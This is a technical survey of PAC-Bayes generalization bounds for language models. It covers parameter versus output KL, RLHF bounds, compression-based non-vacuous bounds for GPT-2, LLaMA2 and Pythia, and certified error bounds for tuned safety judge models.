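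A language model's responses are random even when its weights are fixed. This randomness is separate from the posterior Q, which is a distribution over models, and Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to keep the two apart. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Drawing all the noise beforehand makes the response a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. The noise then counts as part of the data, and Q can still put all its probability on one model.

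In prompt selection, the KL in the bound does compare distributions over text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies the choice of an instruction for a language model whose weights stay frozen, so the prior and posterior are distributions over prompts. Suppose the prior is a language model under which the chosen 40-token instruction has an average negative log-probability of 2 nats per token. The KL is then 80 nats, which adds about 0.07 to McAllester's bound with 10,000 examples. This KL still differs from the RLHF penalty, because it measures how surprising the instruction is rather than how much the responses change.

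### Parameter KL limits output KL

There is a link between the two divergences, but it runs in one direction. Fix any prompt. Suppose someone draws a model h from the posterior Q and then samples a response y from it. Write π_Q(y) for the overall probability of y, averaged over the draw of the model, and π_P(y) for the same average when the model comes from the prior. The data-processing inequality states that

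KL( π_Q ‖ π_P ) ≤ KL( Q ‖ P )

To prove it, consider the pair (h, y). It has probability Q(h) · π_h(y) when the model comes from Q, and P(h) · π_h(y) when the model comes from P. The factor π_h(y) cancels in the ratio, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is exactly KL(Q ‖ P). The pair can also be split the other way round, into the response and then the model that produced it. The log-ratio splits accordingly, which gives

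KL( Q ‖ P ) = KL( π_Q ‖ π_P ) + E_y[ KL( Q(h | y) ‖ P(h | y) ) ]

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality.

The proof doesn't depend on where the prompt came from, so the cap holds for both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. It also covers whole conversations, not only single replies, and has no failure probability. This looks like the guarantee that the argument from closeness was meant to provide.

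The cap applies to averages, though. With a Gaussian prior, π_P describes the base network with fresh noise in its weights, which may be less coherent than the base network itself. With a code, π_P mixes the responses of every adaptor the code can express. In both cases, the cap keeps the tuned model's responses near π_P, which may not be near the base model's responses.

More importantly, the cap preserves the prior's behaviour, not the tuned behaviour. Suppose models drawn from the prior comply with half of all dangerous requests, in both English and Welsh. Tuning on English prompts teaches the model to refuse 99.9% of the time, which gives an output KL of 0.69 nats on those prompts. If the refusals carry over to Welsh, the output KL on Welsh prompts is also 0.69 nats. If the model still complies half the time in Welsh, the KL there is zero. Any cap loose enough to allow the refusals in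 English therefore allows both outcomes in Welsh, and a tighter cap would rule out the refusals before it ruled out the old behaviour.

The cap could still be valuable where the prior's behaviour is good. If models drawn from the prior almost never help with a bioweapon, a low enough parameter KL would keep such help rare. But the KL would have to be very low, because a type of response with probability p under the prior can become certain under the posterior once the cap reaches ln(1/p). A cap of 60 nats therefore allows any type of response with a prior probability of at least e^(−60), or about one in 10^26, to become certain. Even a type of response with a prior probability of one in 10^100 could appear 26% of the time.

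Yet 60 nats is a small parameter KL for a generalization bound. It corresponds to an 11-byte file, and with 10,000 examples it adds only 0.06 to the empirical risk in McAllester's bound. That bound can be tight because it divides the KL by the number of examples, whereas the data-processing inequality allows the full KL on each prompt. A cap of 0.1 nats would keep the probability of a one-in-a-thousand response below 4%, but even a one-bit description corresponds to 0.69 nats.

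### Output KL does not limit parameter KL

The reverse inequality fails. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so the output KL is zero on every prompt. But suppose each unit has 10,000 connections, and the corresponding weights of the two units typically differ by ten times the noise level σ. Then the parameter KL between Gaussians with noise σ centred on the swapped and original weights is a million nats.

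A cleverer prior could count the two networks as the same, but no prior helps in the next example. Developers flip a coin for each of 10,000 prompts and train the model to lean towards "yes" after heads and "no" after tails. The base model gives each answer half the time, and the tuned model gives the favoured one 51% of the time. The output KL is 0.0002 nats per prompt, or 2 nats in total. Yet anyone with the tuned model can recover every coin flip by checking which answer is more likely. A code fixed before the flips needs at least 10,000 bits (6,931 nats) on average to record them, so the tuned model's description length averages at least that much. That adds 0.59 to McAllester's bound, as it should, because the coin flips contain no pattern that could carry over to new prompts.

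RLHF also measures its output KL only on tuning prompts. If none of those prompts are in Welsh, a tuned model could match the reference model exactly on all of them and still behave quite differently in Welsh. So a low KL during training can't be used as the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound. It also doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can change on unfamiliar prompts, whereas a low parameter KL would.

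### A bound for RLHF with both divergences

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound in which the parameter KL and the output log-ratio both appear. They consider n prompts with K sampled responses each, and a learned reward between 0 and 1. Many implementations clip the log-ratio of each response, ln(π/π₀), to the range from −τ to τ, because rare extreme values make training unstable. The theorem limits the gap between the objective as measured on the sample, with the learned reward and clipping, and the true objective, with the reward people actually want and no clipping. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of three errors:

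- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · [ √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2nK) ) ]
- reward-shift error: C · √L
- KL-clipping error: β · E[ |log-ratio − clipped log-ratio| ]

The sampling error is an ordinary PAC-Bayes term and the only part of the bound that contains the parameter KL. It has two square roots because both the prompts and the responses are samples. The factor in front is the range of a single response's possible scores. For example, with 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10, 95% confidence and a parameter KL of 100 nats, this error is 0.22. Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second square root, so for a fixed total number of responses, the bound is tightest when each response is to a new prompt.

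Tang and colleagues give two ways to evaluate the parameter KL. If developers train M checkpoints without using the n prompts, then choose the best one on those prompts, the KL is ln M, or 4.6 nats for a hundred checkpoints. This is small, but the method treats the n prompts as a test set and does not explain why training generalized. The second way models the last stage of training as random motion around an optimum, which produces a Gaussian posterior. Their upper bound on its KL from a Gaussian prior includes the squared distance between the two centres, as in the noise repair above. It also includes a term that grows with the number of weights, and grows further with smaller training steps, which make the posterior narrower.

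The reward-shift error arises because developers train the reward model on responses from the reference model and then apply it to responses from the tuned model. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution. The coverage factor C is √(1 + χ²), where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the tuned model's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. C² is the average, over the old distribution, of the squared ratio of new to old probabilities. If the reference model refuses half the time and the tuned model refuses 90% of the time, C is 1.28. If a response goes from once in a thousand times to half the time, C is 15.8. With a typical reward-model error of 0.05, the second shift adds 0.79 to the bound, which is most of the reward's range.

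Output KL again has only a one-sided relation to this factor. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the output KL. At 8 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues targeted in one run, C is at least 55, and a reward-model error of just 0.02 would push the term above 1. But low output KL does not guarantee a small C. If the probability of one response rises from 10^(−12) to 10^(−3), the output KL is only 0.02 nats while C is 1,000. The bound is very loose in this case, since a response that appears once in a thousand samples can change the average reward by at most 0.001. Still, a developer who watches only the output KL would not know that the bound had become too loose to be useful.

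C is at most the product of a factor for responses and a factor for prompts. The prompt factor depends on how the prompts used for RLHF differ from those used to train the reward model. If some RLHF prompts have no counterpart in the reward model's training data, the theorem does not apply.

Clipping makes the sampling error finite, but it also changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data can't remove. To balance these errors, Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing τ so that it clips a certain fraction of responses, about 4.4% with 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and 95% confidence. The theorem assumes a τ chosen in advance, so they present the rule as a heuristic when developers set τ from the same sample.

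The paper is purely theoretical and does not evaluate the bound for any model. The largest obstacle to calculating it is probably L, which measures the error between the learned reward and the reward people actually want. As the authors note, preference data do not normally reveal this error. The theorem is most useful for showing where each divergence matters. Reducing parameter KL shrinks the sampling error, while the other two errors depend on how the tuned model's responses differ from the reference model's.

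### Other routes to a guarantee

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* applies a PAC-Bayes bound to conversations in which a model must complete a task, such as guessing a hidden object in twenty questions. The bound limits the average number of turns the model needs on new tasks to the sum of three terms: the average number of turns on the training conversations, a complexity term containing the parameter KL, and a penalty for differences between the training tasks and the target tasks.

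The method gives some conversations more weight than others, so an effective sample size replaces n. If half the weight falls on 10 out of 1,000 conversations, the effective sample size is about 40. The paper's reading of KL(Q ‖ P) as deviation from pretrained behaviour is only partly right. By the data-processing inequality, a small parameter KL implies a small average change in behaviour, but the converse does not hold. The theorem also does not specify how widely the prior spreads around the pretrained model, and without that width the KL has no definite value. The experiments compare the rewards that different training methods achieve and do not test the bound.

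Other theorems use the output-KL penalty directly and need no distribution over models. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty can protect the privacy of the people who supply the preference labels. If changing one person's label changes the estimated reward of any response by at most Δ, then exp(r/β) changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), and so does Z. The probability of any response under π* therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β). With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.22, and someone who sees a sampled response learns little about any single label. The result requires data with good enough coverage to keep Δ small. The guarantee applies to a response sampled from the exact optimum, whereas a parameter KL concerns the weights of the whole model.

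Limiting the influence of each example can also give a generalization bound. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability, which measures how much a model's score on any prompt can change when one training prompt changes. They keep the exact output-KL penalty in the objective and obtain an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, with no parameter KL. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features of the prompt and response, and that training has access to this reward. They also assume that the features in the tuning data come to cover the whole feature space as the number of prompts grows. Tang and colleagues do not need a linear reward, but their bound includes the coverage factor and the unobservable reward-model error.

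## Which non-vacuous bounds exist for pretrained language models?

A non-vacuous bound for a language model must guarantee better performance than uniform guessing. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits, per token, and the top guess is almost always wrong. Researchers have computed bounds better than this since December 2023. Most use a prior that contains no knowledge of language and favours networks that fit in small files, so they concern pretraining itself. Only a few base the prior on a pretrained model, which is required for the argument from closeness.

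### Whole documents as samples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) gave the first such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They pretrained GPT-2-style networks on OpenWebText, a collection of web documents with about 9 billion tokens.

The theorem requires independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a text depend heavily on each other. Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted each whole document as one example, which makes the sample much smaller, with millions of documents instead of billions of tokens. The loss on a document, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave each token.

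The theorem also needs a bounded loss. A model that gives the true next token a probability of 10^(−12) pays 40 bits for it, and the price has no upper limit. The remedy is to mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · p(token) + α/V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the loss on a token is at most log₂(V/α), or 18.9 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. The complexity term in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss. A larger α narrows that range but raises the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α, and encoding the choice adds three bits to the description length.

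File size was the hardest problem, because the bound grows with the model's description length. When the researchers trained the 124-million-weight network normally and then compressed it, their bound was 70.76 bits per token. Their SubLoRA method brought it below 15.6 bits. SubLoRA starts from random weights, which anyone can reproduce from a short seed. Training then adds a low-rank change, as in LoRA, to the attention layers and the output layer. A fixed random projection generates that change from a short list of numbers, much as in the experiments of Aghajanyan and colleagues. The lists held 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, each rounded to one of 11 or 17 levels. A list of 25,000 numbers with 11 levels takes at most 11 kilobytes. With 8 million documents and α = 0.1, a file of that size adds about 1.2 bits per token to the training loss.

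The best bound for this network was 12.12 bits per token. The best bound on its top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong, was 96.4%. LoRA without the projection gave 13.09 bits per token and a vacuous bound on top-1 error. Larger networks, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly lower bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits per token.

However, the network with the guarantee is a poor language model. Its loss on held-out text is 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the normally trained network. One of its samples begins "th he the startedt at its". Even a network trained on sequences with their tokens shuffled got a non-vacuous bound in bits, so a model can get a bound at this level without learning any grammar.

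### Single tokens as samples

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens instead. Their proof replaces independence with a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. For each position i in the text, take the loss a model would have on average if someone drew the next token afresh, and subtract the loss it actually had:

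Z_i = E[ loss_i | text before i ] − loss_i

Z_i averages zero whatever the earlier text was. The sum of the Z_i therefore behaves like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game with limited stakes, where each round may depend on earlier rounds but the total is rarely far from zero. Azuma's inequality bounds how far from zero the sum is likely to get. It has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, with tokens in place of independent examples. A union bound weighted by the prior then extends the result to all candidate models at once.

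There are now 9 billion examples for OpenWebText and 1.2 trillion for Amber, a public collection of web text, papers and code. With samples this large, even model files of several gigabytes can give useful bounds. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore use ordinary pretrained models and compress them only by quantization, storing each weight in a few bits. The prior is again a code for files, and the bound again applies to the smoothed log loss on the next token. The table shows bounds for several models, with the LLaMA2 models stored at two bits per weight.

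| Model | Examples | Bits per token | Top-1 error | Guessing, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | documents | 12.12 | 96.4% | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | tokens | 10.49 | 90.4% | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large, quantized | tokens | 10.47 | 89.5% | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | tokens | 4.28 | 47.6% | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | tokens | 4.54 | 49.1% | 14.97 |
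| LLaMA2-70B | tokens | 6.14 | 56.2% | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | tokens | 6.40 | 58.3% | 14.97 |

(The paper's main text lists 6.39 bits for LLaMA2-70B, but in its full results that figure belongs to the chat version.)

The 70B model predicts text better than the 7B model but has a worse bound because its file is ten times larger. If the loss has a range of 18 bits, the complexity term is about 1.1 bits per token for the 7B model and 3.6 for the 70B model.

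Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for simple frequency tables. A table of how often each token occurs gives 11.3 bits. A table of which token follows which gives 10.5, and SubLoRA's token-level bound is no better than that. Quantized GPT-2 small gets a much lower bound of 7.6 bits, while tables that use more preceding tokens do worse because they need too much space. The 7.6-bit bound therefore reflects something about long-range structure in text.

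### Only contexts already seen

The larger sample comes with a serious restriction on what the bound covers. The bounded quantity is an average over the contexts that occurred in the data, with only the next token drawn afresh. If the data include a letter to a landlord, for example, the bound covers how well the model would predict the next word at each point in the letter, had the writer chosen a different one. It does not cover the rest of the letter that would have followed from that choice. The model's behaviour in contexts missing from the data does not affect the bounded quantity.

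Lotfi and colleagues state this restriction but argue that the quantity is still informative, because many continuations are plausible at most points in a text, so a model can't do well just by remembering which token came next. They also estimated the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, sampling the new tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found a correlation of 98% with accuracy on other tasks. But four models from one family are weak evidence. The correlation is also for the estimated quantity rather than the bound, which rises from 7.61 bits for GPT-2 small to 10.47 bits for GPT-2 large even though the larger model does better on those tasks.

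The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and ask a model for mutations. A small model trained on antibody sequences had a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing. The restriction is much more damaging for a chatbot, because a user's prompt is a context and most prompts are new, so the bound gives no guarantee about the responses to them. The document-level bounds do cover new documents, but they apply to models that write very poorly.

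### Why the chat results do not measure alignment

The chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta tuned for dialogue, had looser bounds than the base versions in every comparison. The difference was 0.25 to 0.35 bits per token across three model sizes and three levels of quantization. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that tuning for dialogue hurts next-token prediction.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns how well the models predict web text. A chat model has as many weights as its base model, so at the same precision their files are about the same size and their complexity terms are nearly equal. The chat model's looser bound must therefore come almost entirely from a higher loss on the sample. The gap between loss on the sample and loss on fresh data could be the same for both models.

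Good tuning can raise a model's loss on web text. Suppose a web page gives instructions for making a poison. A base model that assigns high probability to each step gets a low loss. A chat model that has learned to refuse requests for such instructions may assign the steps less probability and get a higher loss. Tuning that damaged the model could raise the loss by as much. To measure alignment, the loss would have to score the model's own responses, for instance by counting how often it helps with dangerous requests.

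The prior is also unsuitable for studying tuning. The complexity term it produces counts the whole file of the chat model, including what the base model had already learned, so it does not measure how far tuning moved the model.

### Compute-optimal models

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how these bounds change as models and their training data grow together. A compute-optimal model has the combination of size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power. The best ratio is about 20 training tokens per weight. The researchers used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and the public dataset those models were trained on.

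Their theorem also treats tokens as examples, and the prior is again a code for quantized weights. Its main improvement is an inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies. With N weights, D tokens and b bits per weight, the complexity per token is roughly

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

and the bound adds four terms to the training loss:

C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + quantization gap

The first term is the complexity multiplied by the loss from uniform guessing. In the second term, Σ measures how much the loss on each token varies around the value expected under the model's own predictions. The third term accounts for smoothing, and the last is the loss added by rounding the weights.

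Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens and three bits per weight. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms add about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2 nats. The total is well below the loss from random guessing, which is about 11 nats. Azuma's inequality would give 2.6 nats for the complexity term alone, compared with 1.2 nats for the new first term.

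On the real models, stored at four bits per weight, the bound improved with size. The loss varied less in larger models, and rounding did less damage. But the two biggest terms did not shrink, because they depend on the number of training tokens per weight, which was fixed at 20. The trend excludes the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, because quantization failed on it. Developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which tightens the bound. At 200 tokens per weight, with the other numbers unchanged, the four terms would total about 0.4 nats.

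Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information the weights contain without storing the weights. In their thought experiment, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each token with the current network, and both networks then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The estimate of the information in the model is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to send the same text using the finished model. This equals the area between the training curve and the final loss.

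For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, while the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the weights, so the information per token fell with scale. The resulting bounds were still looser than those from quantization at Pythia's sizes. By extrapolation, the new estimate should become smaller than the quantization estimate between 20 and 30 billion weights. It is also only an estimate of the description length, because there might be a shorter way to encode the text with the finished model.

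The theorem also applies only to contexts already seen. Finzi and colleagues add that a bound on the quality of a model's generated text might be more relevant than one on how well it predicts natural text.

### Bounds from 2026

Two bounds from February 2026 take different approaches, but neither improves on the token-level figures for next-token prediction. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) keep the trained model fixed and evaluate it on held-out text. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their complexity term counts the ways of choosing the features in use, which amounts to a uniform prior over sets of features. The bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97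 bits. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for a fixed model, but their aim was to connect generalization to the sparsity of the features.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of the model people use, whereas most guarantees cover only a compressed copy. It first bounds the error of a simpler surrogate model, then uses fresh unlabelled examples to bound how often the surrogate and the original disagree. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 10% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 13%. The bound doesn't depend on the original model's complexity, and the prior applies only to the surrogate. The language experiments used GPT-2 and a smaller model, DistilBERT, to classify product reviews as positive or negative. The method would be harder to apply to open-ended text, because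 two good answers to the same prompt seldom match word for word.

In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that a simple probabilistic model generates the text, then derive how quickly a transformer's error should fall with the number and length of documents. Their result includes unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a numerical bound for any real model.

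### Putting a pretrained model in the prior

In a small experiment directly relevant to the argument from closeness, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, starting once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. In both cases SubLoRA described the change in weights with 30,000 numbers. The bound on the error rate was 35.3% from the pretrained start and 71.7% from the random start, compared with 50% for guessing.

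Since the two changes had the same number of trainable parameters, most of this difference probably comes from training error rather than the KL term. After pretraining, a small change seems to be enough to reach a good solution. The guarantee is weak, though. A model that always answered that the two questions have different meanings would be wrong on only about 37% of the pairs in this dataset. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the bound from the pretrained start was 38.9%, while always answering "grammatical" would be wrong about 30% of the time.

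Zhu and colleagues got much stronger results in July 2026 with their code for small adaptors on a frozen four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B. They bounded the share of wrong answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the tuned model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Some of the gain over the base model may come from learning the required answer format, because the automatic checker rejected answers without it.

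The training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks per subject, far more than the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. In the three subjects with about half a million tasks or fewer, a description length of about a kilobyte still lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 to 8 points. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adaptor gave a vacuous bound. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the larger adaptors used to train them. These runs did not use the optional output-KL penalty.

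In all of these cases, the pretrained model is only the starting point for decoding a file. Of the computed cases, prompt selection comes closest to using the pretrained model itself as the prior, because a language model's own probabilities supply the prior weights. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Google researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label online comments as hate speech or not. They ran an automatic search for the instruction with the best bound on the error rate.

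The bound depended heavily on the text given to the language model before it assigned the instruction a probability. With no introduction, the search produced "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", which had a KL of 44.5 nats and an error bound of 88%. With a short introduction saying that the task was detecting hate speech, the search produced "Is this hate speech?". The KL fell to 17.4 nats and the bound to 47%, at 90% confidence. The measured test error was 11%. The researchers had only 150 to 300 examples and used a fairly loose formula. With 250 examples, Seeger's form would give a bound of about 32% for the same training error and KL. According to the paper, Akinwande and colleagues had earlier found bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image-classification prompts, using much more data.

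The researchers also ran the search for accuracy alone. It produced a long instruction listing characteristics such as race, religion and sexual orientation, with a KL of 83.3 nats. This instruction had the lowest training error, at 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, higher than the short question's. This would be expected if closeness to the prior protects against overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

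## Are there non-vacuous bounds for safety tuning itself?

Non-vacuous bounds exist for one kind of safety tuning, which teaches language models to judge whether text is safe. Lamb and colleagues published these bounds in November 2026, and the best are within a percentage point of the models' measured error. Nobody seems to have computed a bound for the assistants that write the text.

### What the judges do

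A judge, or guardrail model, classifies a prompt, a response or both as safe or unsafe. Developers use judges to filter what an assistant sends to users, since people can't read all of it. Services differ in what they count as unsafe, so developers may want to tune an existing judge on examples labelled under their own service's rules.

Lamb and colleagues tuned five judges: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The makers of these models had already tuned all five to recognize unsafe content, so the bound's penalty counts only the last adjustment to a working judge.

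The examples came from four public datasets. BeaverTails is the largest, with 300,567 question-answer pairs and answers from the model Alpaca-7B. Aegis 2.0 has 28,984 conversations with responses from Mistral-7B. OpenAI Moderation has 1,344 user prompts and no responses. Egida has 792 examples, all of them jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into an unsafe answer), with responses from ten open-weight models.

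The judges were trained on these examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the bound is computed from the same examples. Its loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A certificate is a bound computed for one particular judge, and it covers new examples from the same source, including the same model writing the responses. The BeaverTails certificates therefore apply to judging Alpaca-7B's answers. To get one for a different assistant, a developer would have to label some of that assistant's answers and recompute the bound.

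### An adaptor in ten bytes

Only the adaptor's length counts in the bound, because the frozen judge is part of the decoder. Even so, an ordinary LoRA adaptor is far too long to give a non-vacuous bound. Lamb and colleagues took the smallest one for the 1-billion-weight Llama Guard, rounded its numbers to two bits each and compressed the file, and it still took up about 810,000 bits.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a much smaller adaptor called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W₀ of the frozen model as follows:

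W = W₀ + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ

- U, Σ and V describe the few strongest directions of W₀ and come from a standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition.
- P₁ to P_u are small random matrices, which anyone can regenerate from a seed.
- v₁ to v_u are the only numbers that training changes.

Like SubLoRA, the method uses fixed random matrices to expand a short list of trained numbers. In the version most relevant here, all the matrices in a layer share a single list of one, two or four numbers.

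Storing those numbers in a few bits requires a scale. Each number is stored as a whole-number code, and multiplying the code by the scale gives an approximation of the original number. With two bits, the codes are −1, 0 and 1. If the trained numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 and the scale is 0.6, the codes are 1, 0 and −1, and the judge uses 0.6, 0 and −0.6 instead of the trained numbers.

Each layer usually has its own 16-bit scale. In the larger Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits, but the 32 scales take 512. Lamb and colleagues replaced them with a single scale for the whole network and called the result LoRA-GT. This reduces the total from 576 bits to 80, or ten bytes.

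Two-bit rounding raised the judges' error on the certification sample by 6.5 percentage points on average, and four-bit rounding raised it by 0.4. Two bits still gave better bounds on the two small datasets, where each extra bit loosens the bound more, but four bits gave better bounds on the two large ones.

### One certificate, step by step

Suppose an 80-bit judge mislabels 10% of the 792 Egida examples. The bound takes three steps.

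1. The code for the file's own length adds 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, or 63.1 nats.
2. The version of Catoni's bound that Lamb and colleagues use adds ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) for confidence. With n = 792 and δ = 0.05 this is 6.7 nats. The sum is 69.8 nats, or 0.088 per example.
3. The limit is the largest error rate p for which kl(0.10 ‖ p) is at most 0.088. That is 26.9%.

So with 95% confidence, the judge mislabels at most about 27% of fresh examples. McAllester's form of the bound would give 31%. The real file also records the random seed, the chosen settings and whether a compressor was used, but 15 more bits would raise the limit only to about 28%. Using a separate scale for each layer would matter much more, raising the same judge's limit to 59%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

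If a judge makes no errors on n examples and its adaptor can be described in ℓ bits, the upper bound on its error rate on new examples is roughly 1 − 2^(−ℓ/n). This bound is below 50% only if the adaptor takes less than one bit per example. If the judge mislabels 14% of the sample, the adaptor must take less than about 0.4 bits per example to keep the bound below 50%.

Ordinary LoRA fails this test even on BeaverTails, where its adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The shortest comes to 2.7 bits per example, which would give a limit of 84% for a judge that made no errors and about 93% for one that mislabelled 14% of the sample.

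### The results

LoRA-GT had the tightest bound and ordinary LoRA had a vacuous bound in all 40 combinations of five judges, four datasets and two kinds of loss. The table gives the range for classification error across the five judges. LoRA-XS is an adaptor of intermediate size.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-XS, bound | LoRA-GT, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
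| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 96.1–99.6% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 88.5–96.5% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 31.5–39.7% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the LoRA-GT bounds are between 0.6 and 1.8 points above the test error, so there is almost nothing left to gain from a better theorem. The price is a test error 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with ordinary LoRA. Lamb and colleagues call the cost generally slight. That is fair for most of the BeaverTails judges but generous elsewhere. On Egida the short adaptors raised the error by 3 to 9 points from a starting level of about 10%, and for the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis the error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. (Egida has only 196 test examples, so its figures are rough.)

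The size of the judge had little effect on the bounds. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion weights, is more than ten times as large as the smallest judge, but its bounds were similar. The theory predicts this when the complexity penalty counts only the change made to the frozen model.

The second kind of loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a judge gives to "unsafe" and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). It measures whether a judge's stated confidence can be trusted. A judge that answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25. The LoRA-GT bounds were below this on BeaverTails, between 0.129 and 0.160, but above it on Egida, between 0.307 and 0.337. Lamb and colleagues count both sets of bounds as non-vacuous, but by that standard the Egida bounds are vacuous.

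A coin toss is also a low standard for classification error. If 30% of the examples in a dataset were unsafe, a judge that always answered "safe" would be wrong 30% of the time, which is about as low as some of the certified error bounds in the table. The results tables also list each judge's error only after tuning, so they do not show how much of the certified accuracy comes from the tuning.

### Shorter adaptors did not generalize better

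Lamb and colleagues stress that ranking adaptor types by description length gives the same order as ranking them by bound in 39 of the 40 cases, and they conclude that simple adaptations are enough for reliable judges. But the formula for the bound includes description length, so longer adaptors get looser bounds unless a much lower training error compensates. The match is therefore not independent evidence that simplicity helps.

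The judges tuned with ordinary LoRA had no guarantee, and their descriptions were thousands of times longer than those of the LoRA-GT judges, yet they had a lower test error in all 40 cases. The comparison slightly favours ordinary LoRA because Lamb and colleagues reported the LoRA settings with the lowest test error, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain.

This matters for the argument from closeness because a short description is sufficient for a guarantee but was not necessary for these judges to generalize. A developer who insisted on the guarantee would have had to deploy a worse judge.

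### The held-out alternative

A developer could also test the judge on labelled examples not used in tuning. If a judge mislabels 10% of 792 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 14.3%, and the sharper inequality behind Seeger's form limits it to 12.8%. The PAC-Bayes limit for the same error and number of examples was 27%.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the held-out test needs 792 extra labels. Lamb and colleagues' main argument for PAC-Bayes is that labelled safety data are scarce and every example held out for testing is lost to training. They varied the held-out set from 0.1% to 50% of each dataset. With very small held-out sets, the PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter, by as much as 27 points on Egida. The held-out test became tighter at around 10% of the data for Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at around 1% for Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two never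 differed by more than 3 points.

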